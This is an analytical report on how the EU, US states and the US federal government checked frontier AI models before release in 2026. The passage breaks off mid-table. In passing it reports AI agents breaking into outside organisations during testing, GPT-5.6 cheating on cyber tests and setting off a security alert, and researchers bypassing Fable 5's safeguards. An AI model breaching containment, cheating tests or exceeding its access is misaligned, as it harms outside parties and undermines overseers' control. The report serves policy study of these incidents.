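The Code's deadlines do not bind a company that has not signed it, but the company still has to notify the Commission within two weeks and carry out the duties in Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers can show compliance through the Code or by "alternative adequate means". A non-signatory might, for example, reassess its model once a year if it could persuade the AI Office that this was enough. It also has no duty to deliver a Model Report on launch day, so the AI Office may have to ask for the evidence.

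A company that doesn't sign the Code has to build and defend its own case for compliance, whereas a signatory knows roughly what the AI Office expects. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. On this account, the office judges non-signatories by the Code's content too, even if it doesn't hold them to the Code's dates.

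### Can the AI Office stop a launch?

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's preferred first step before it uses its formal powers.

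A press article, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission's own description of these powers mentions neither evaluation before release nor a waiting period in which a provider must hold a model for official review. Withdrawal and recall only make sense for a model that is already available.

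It is less clear whether the AI Office can restrict a model's availability before launch. The Office might try to do so if a company notified it of a model that it considered dangerous. The guidelines would help its case because they start a model's life cycle at pre-training, but the company could answer that a model still in development is outside the Act's definition. No court has tested these arguments. For now, the AI Office can question a company before launch and act against a model on the market, but it has no established way to block a first release. If the company publishes the weights, action after release may come too late, since a recall cannot reach every downloaded copy.

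The office is first known to have used the powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to several providers. Those with models that pose systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that officials wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models. Officials also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor a model's use after release. A company that ignores a request can receive another, and then a fine.

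The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the Hugging Face break-in. In the other, according to Constantin, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

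The Commission confirmed the requests to both companies in November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Because both known incidents happened during testing, the case may show how far the Commission thinks its powers extend before market entry. Up to early December, the only publicly known uses of these powers were requests for information.

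The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, left this timetable largely unchanged. The consolidated text of Article 52 shows no change, and enforcement for frontier models began on schedule. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the package postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without a person's consent, from 2 December 2026.

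In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the AI Office to be able to verify claims about compute and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Verification would take staff, and when the Code appeared in 2025, the chairs of its safety chapter backed expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

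## What must be published at release under US state law?

US state laws require the developer to publish a "transparency report" on its website by the day it deploys a model, whereas the EU's Model Report goes to officials in confidence. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The New York and Illinois versions take effect on 1 January 2027, so the only record so far of how these laws work in practice comes from California.

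All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can pass 10^26 FLOP after its original training run.

### What goes into the report

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish seven items "before, or concurrently with" deploying a model, according to the text reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). They are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. These items could fit on half a page and include no findings about the model's dangers.

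Large frontier developers must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their own safety frameworks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up below that threshold can therefore use investors' money to train a frontier model and launch it without publishing anything about its risks. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes $500 million during 2027 does not become large until January 2028.

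The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition. The definition also omits large-scale manipulation of people, which the EU Code covers. Companies may report on these dangers, but the law doesn't require them to.

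A developer can meet the whole duty by including the required information in a system card or another larger document. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, which includes a trial by twelve biologists, contains far more than the law requires. The law requires only "summaries", with no minimum number of tests and no standard for their quality, so a few paragraphs might be enough. The EU Code, by contrast, requires all the relevant results and random samples of the model's answers, though the public doesn't normally see them.

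Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could presumably keep some information out of a report, although such a clause would be harder to apply to a general release.

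### No waiting period and no veto

SB 53 sets the date of publication but mostly lets the developer choose when to assess its model. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. In practice this should mean testing before launch. A developer that skips a pre-release test it promised in its framework breaks the law, but it decides what to promise.

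A developer can publish its report and release the model to customers at the same time. It doesn't have to send the report to any official, no official has to read it, and no official can use the Act to delay or block the release. The attorney general can sue afterwards for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a large developer publishes no report, misleads the public about its compliance or departs from its framework. The Act mentions court orders only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

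A smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law, but the Act's penalties apply only to large developers.

A company must publish its report at release, but it has 30 days after materially changing its framework to publish the new version and explain the change. It could therefore relax a safeguard, release a model under the revised framework and publish that framework a few weeks later. The report might reveal the change, since it must summarise how the company followed the framework, but the explanation could still come after the launch.

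### New York and Illinois

The reporting duty in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word. The duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is also nearly identical, except that it requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format. Neither reporting duty includes a waiting period.

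| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Transparency reports due from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework due from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Large developers file a disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |
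| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |

The Daily Herald, a newspaper in Illinois, is the source for the Illinois penalty. The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an article from the law firm Wiley.

A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and contains nothing about what a model can do. The developer must renew it every two years or when the details change. Officials might refuse a licence, but the Act gives them no grounds for refusing a disclosure statement. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which a company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford.

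New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office might use that power to ask for safety information earlier, but the rulemaking section contains nothing about making a company wait for permission.

Lawyers disagree about how consistent these laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see a growing patchwork. The first description is more accurate for release-day reports, because one system card with machine-readable summaries should satisfy all three states. The laws differ more on other duties. For example, California normally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the other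 two allow 72 hours.

In 2027, a large developer's report in Illinois must summarise the assessments it made under its safety framework, although the state doesn't require a framework until 2028. This mismatch should matter little in practice, because the same company will normally need a framework for California and New York.

### When the Illinois audits happen

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls this requirement a first for a US state AI law. The audit is not tied to any model release.

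If an auditor delivers its first report on 1 December 2028, the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state. A model released in February 2028 would have been in use for about ten months before the public could read the audit. A model released in late December might not be covered until the next audit. If releases continue at their 2026 pace, the company may have replaced either model by the time the public can read the audit that covers it.

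The auditor checks whether the company substantially complied with its duties, including the framework and the release-day reports, and assesses its internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the model again. But the auditor can read the full versions of documents that the company redacted for the public. A company tempted to describe its model too favorably on launch day would know that an outsider may later compare the summary with the evidence behind it.

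The law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. According to the Daily Herald, amendments clarifying the auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and the group Secure AI. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

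### How the ban on dangerous releases disappeared

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It also would have required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026).

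CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it had reason to favor that explanation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses the more specific problem that rules based on training compute can miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. That objection applies equally to SB 53, in which California kept the compute threshold but dropped the ban.

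After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53 turned much of this approach into law. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Legislators removed two features of earlier drafts of SB 53, yearly outside audits from 2030 and a power for the attorney general to make rules. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, which the legislature can adopt or reject.

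In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom on behalf of OpenAI, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat companies that follow certain federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. The final Act allows something similar only for incident reports, and only for federal rules that are at least about as strict, so a company can't use it to avoid the transparency report.

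New York had the same argument a year later, and its ban got further. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties ran to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The resulting amendment replaced the whole article with a text modelled on California's, which dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

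Neither ban would have required approval before launch. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state would have had to go to court if it disagreed. So the states gave up less control over timing than it might seem, but they did lose a legal limit on how dangerous a released model could be. Under SB 53, a company could publish a report describing a grave risk and release the model the same day, as long as its framework allowed this. Other laws, such as those on negligence, might still make the company pay for any resulting harm.

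The argument for starting with disclosure is serious. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, says legislators face a dilemma because acting too early can lock in ineffective policies, while waiting too long leaves people exposed. Publication helps by producing evidence for better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), in which John Bailey compares the three state laws for AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. AEI is a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation.

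Both arguments depend on the published information being true and reasonably complete. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check this. The group expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and it quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". The Stanford analysis also criticizes the law for requiring companies to disclose their intentions but not to show that their safeguards work. Illinois's audits will partly address the first objection, but not until 2028.

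### Did developers publish on time in 2026?

Before SB 53, publication depended on each company's practices. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before its model card, explaining that the release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. The preamble to SB 53 states that not all developers were reporting consistently. Google's explanation would no longer justify the delay, since a model that the public can use counts as deployed whatever its maker calls it. Whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model would depend on its training compute rather than OpenAI's judgment.

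The first public dispute under the new law was over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and published a safety report with it, on time. But the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by ignoring the framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

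OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk. For such models, the framework calls for safeguards against an AI that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and said it was confident it had complied. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, but said the safety report had clarified what the framework meant.

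The critics were not persuaded. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously and argued that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which helped sponsor SB 53, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI may have always intended its safety rule to mean what it later said. But it explained the rule in the same document that cleared its new model, which invites the suspicion that it adapted the rule to the model. The law's good-faith exception would not resolve this, because it protects honest and reasonable statements, not failures to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny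 an investigation.

The disclosure partly worked, because OpenAI had to publish a framework and a report, and outsiders could compare them within days of the launch. But customers were already using the model by then, and a penalty could not have changed that.

We can't infer from this case how often other developers published late or published too little. Anthropic also issued long system cards in 2026, including one for Mythos Preview, but both it and OpenAI were publishing such cards before any law required them. Compliance would be easier to judge if a public body compared the date of every release with the date of its report, but SB 53 doesn't assign anyone that task. California officials must report yearly on safety incidents, whistleblowers' complaints and the law's definitions, but these reports don't have to cover late or missing transparency reports. New York's office will at least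 publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders will know which developers' launches to monitor.

### When does an update need a new report?

A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but none of the three laws defines the term. Each large developer must explain in its public framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, and the attorney general can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its own explanation. But a developer could count only very large changes or describe its method vaguely. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish any criteria.

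The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did markedly better than the earlier one in AISI's simulated attacks. A company might have to report such an improvement if it defines substantial modification by test results, but might not if it defines it by the amount of extra training. The EU Code is stricter here, because its signatories must update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially.

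It is also unclear what counts as a modification. The laws refer to a modified version of a "frontier model", which they define by its training, but a developer can make a model more dangerous without further training by loosening its safeguards or connecting it to new tools. If Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.1 first and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 a month later, a lawyer could argue that there was no modified model to report because the two share the same weights. The better reading is probably that removing an important safeguard does modify the version customers receive, but this isn't explicit in the laws.

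### When does a staged release count?

Under all three laws, a developer deploys a model by making it available to an outsider to use, alter, copy or build into other software. The laws exclude access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois also excludes access for research. The definition is clear for internal use, which triggers no public report, and for a launch open to everyone, which does. Large developers must still send the state confidential summaries of any risk assessments they make of internal use.

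A testing organisation or government institute that examines a model before launch falls under the exclusion for evaluation. The exclusion probably doesn't cover a selected partner that uses the model to find flaws in its own software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, because the partner is using it for real work. Customers with early access are harder to classify because they often use the model in their actual business and also tell the developer what went wrong. Whether the report is due then depends on which purpose was the main one, and the developer has an interest in calling the arrangement a test.

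The laws are vague about whether a developer must publish another report when it widens access to a model that some customers already have. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a "new" model. If twenty companies get the model in April and everybody gets it in July, with no change to the model, the developer could argue that the April report was enough. But that report might describe the risks from twenty vetted companies, each bound by contract, and include little about anonymous users. Its list of intended uses and restrictions would also be out of date. The counterargument is that the model is still new to the public in July, and that opening it to them is a separate deployment. A cautious developer would publish an updated report in July.

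The public reporting duty does not cover models that never reach a customer. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies are still training and evaluating their models, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test a month earlier, and the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

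## What happened when the US government asked to see models first?

The state laws don't give officials access to models before launch, but federal officials already had access because developers had agreed to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation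 signed frontier AI national security testing*.

Britain's AISI also depends on developers' consent, because no British statute obliges a company to submit a model. Companies sometimes give it extensive access anyway. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI could read the model's full written reasoning, which it could not do for the older models it used as a comparison. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found no confirmed case of the model sabotaging safety research, but the model tried to cheat in 12% of samples in tests of cyber skill. On one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. AISI could report these findings to OpenAI but could not block the model's release.

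### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

On its first day in office, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that made companies submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Through 2025, its officials argued that regulating AI would help China. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration changed its position in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Anthropic chose to limit that release, but the model's hacking ability alarmed Washington.

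By early May the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans. Some officials wanted the government to get new models first without being able to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for this early access, but some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order President Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), settled on 30 days.

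The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review process, including a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for it. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses that threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". A company can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

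The order puts the 30-day window before the partners get the model, although many press reports described it as 30 days before public release. A company that used the whole window and then spent six weeks with partners would show officials its model about ten weeks before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that companies don't have to wait out the month, or even wait for the testers to finish.

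The threshold covers only cyber skill, so a model that gave exceptional help with biological weapons but was ordinary at hacking would apparently not be covered. The EU Code, by contrast, requires companies to assess both risks.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This stops officials from reading a licensing power into the order, but it does not remove powers they have from elsewhere, and a later section preserves the authority departments already have by law. The Commerce Department used such an authority ten days later.

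### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable went on general sale, while the less restricted Mythos went only to a small group of partners, as with the later 5.1 versions. In the weeks before the release, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

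At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Quartz (2026) reports that it had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Fable's filters deliberately block many harmless requests to leave a margin for error, and Anthropic maintains that the technique only got requests within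 that margin through. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but the government published neither the directive nor its reasons, so outsiders could not compare the two sides.

The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly often about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but a letter barring all foreign nationals from a product already on sale had no precedent. Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year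 after a dispute over military use of its models.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

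The terms of the return also covered future launches. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the department's letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's commitments, including one to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Weeks of testing before launch, with two governments taking part, did not prevent a dispute three days after launch. The testers may have missed the technique. But Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, short testing was less of a problem than the lack of agreement on how bad a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale that would score a bypass by how much an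 attacker gains from it, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

### The thirteen days of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials since before Anthropic's models went offline. On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to make sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Unlike in Anthropic's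 case, no one had reported a particular failure of the safeguards.

OpenAI complied on Friday 26 June. About 20 partners got access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In practice, OpenAI sent officials a list of names and got feedback. According to the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives could not give details of how the White House was judging the names. They expected to add more customers the following week, including some abroad.

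OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limits as the best route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI judged the model fit for general use with safeguards. Sol had found bugs and parts of an attack on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but had not produced a complete working attack.

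The point about defenders has some merit, since OpenAI's tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A hospital that was not among the 20 partners lost two weeks of the model's help, but so did any criminal waiting for the launch. OpenAI's argument holds only if the delay hurt defenders more than it hindered attackers.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the company had the green light, and late that night OpenAI announced the launch for Thursday. A White House official disputed the term "green light" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

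| Model | What the government did | Restricted from | Access restored or opened | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Export directive | 12 June | 26 June, for some US organisations | 14 |
| Fable 5 | Export directive | 12 June | 1 July, for everyone | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | Request | 26 June | 9 July, for everyone | 13 |

The government may not have caused all of the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of tests before launch, in which people would try to break the safeguards. Two weeks from 26 June ends on 10 July, a day after the actual launch. The government caused no delay if OpenAI would have finished those tests before launching anyway, but it caused a 13-day delay if OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone on 26 June and continued testing afterwards.

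The public evidence does not settle which. OpenAI's open objection suggests that it lost something, because a company has little reason to complain about a process that fits inside its own schedule. The documents are slight evidence for the opposite. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June and a new version at launch. The new version's summary adds that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and that the company was taking "a more conservative approach". So OpenAI may have used the fortnight to tighten the safeguards, or it may only have described them more fully. Officials might also have delayed the model before 26 June, but no earlier launch date is public.

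The state laws are vague about staged releases. The two system cards show that OpenAI published a report when the first 20 partners got the model and updated the report when the model became available to everyone.

### A framework that few people have read

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group that also included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and various smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that the White House did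 not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely on memory.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed on it. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, they say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Various officials share the review, with no single office in charge. The models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. During the 30 days, only certain employees could use a model. Axios does not specify whether these are the government's employees or the developer's. This matters because limits on a developer's staff would also restrict internal use.

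Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. This gives testers better evidence about what customers will get, including the safeguards. But testers then find any serious problem late, when customers are waiting and the company has little time to retrain the model.

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending it to such models. An extension would do little about Chinese developers, because the process works only if companies want to stay in the government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese companies have no such motive. The final text also has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents that models cause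 before release, even though the administration completed the text within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face.

In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their letter as arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules. Semafor had earlier reported a fear in the industry that companies that had not been briefed would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the letter, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and argued that it cannot work if only the companies know the rules, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

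The complaint about favouring large firms is partly right. Three big developers commented on the draft, and most small ones never saw it. For now the small ones may not lose much, since the framework excludes open models and probably doesn't cover less advanced systems. The large firms are also the ones whose launches are delayed. The disadvantage would fall on a company about to reach the frontier, which would have to plan a launch, promise dates to customers and raise money without knowing whether officials will want its model for a month, or what they will look for.

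It makes sense to classify the cyber test, because attackers would learn from a published test what the government worries about, and developers could train for it. That reason does not apply to deadlines, confidentiality terms or the choice of trusted partners. The order does not classify the framework, and the White House has offered little explanation. An official told Axios only that the government does not have to "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified.

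### Was this approval?

The order created no power to block a release, and OpenAI followed a request that it was free to refuse, so legally this was not approval before launch.

In practice, OpenAI had good reason to doubt that freedom. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced the best models of its main rival, Anthropic, off the market. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, presumably before the directive arrived. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position can hardly risk losing its flagship product at 90 minutes' notice. The administration's language was also inconsistent. One official insisted that nobody grants permission, but Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that the government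 had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

GPT-5.6 therefore needed approval in effect, because officials vetted the first customers and the general launch waited until they were satisfied. With Fable 5, the government acted after the launch and by a binding order. The model's return did need official approval, under a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, describes an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. They worry less about the checking than about the lack of published criteria and of any appeal. Like a Chinese company still correcting its model for the internet regulator, OpenAI had no refusal to challenge. Anthropic had the most cause for complaint, but it still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases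 through a transparent process set out in statute. Some members of Congress have proposed creating such a process.

It is harder to tell whether the practice outlasted July. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Anthropic has promised early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. But the order does not require anyone to announce a review. When a later model launches on time, outsiders cannot tell whether officials reviewed it and had no objections, asked for changes in private, or never saw it. The practice would be tested more clearly if a developer declined a request to wait and launched anyway. The Commerce Department could respond with another directive, a right it has already reserved in Anthropic's case.

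## How much do checks before launch slow releases?

A hypothetical company trains a frontier model in 2027. The run uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days, or 3 × 10^24 a day, so it passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on day 4 and the American states' threshold of 10^26 on day 34. Staff start using the model on day 100, and the company plans to launch a chatbot based on it in the EU, the United States and China on day 190. The company is a large developer that has signed the EU Code and has never offered an AI service in China. It estimates its compute the day before training starts and takes all the time each rule allows.

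| Where | What the company must do | By which day | Wait added to the launch |
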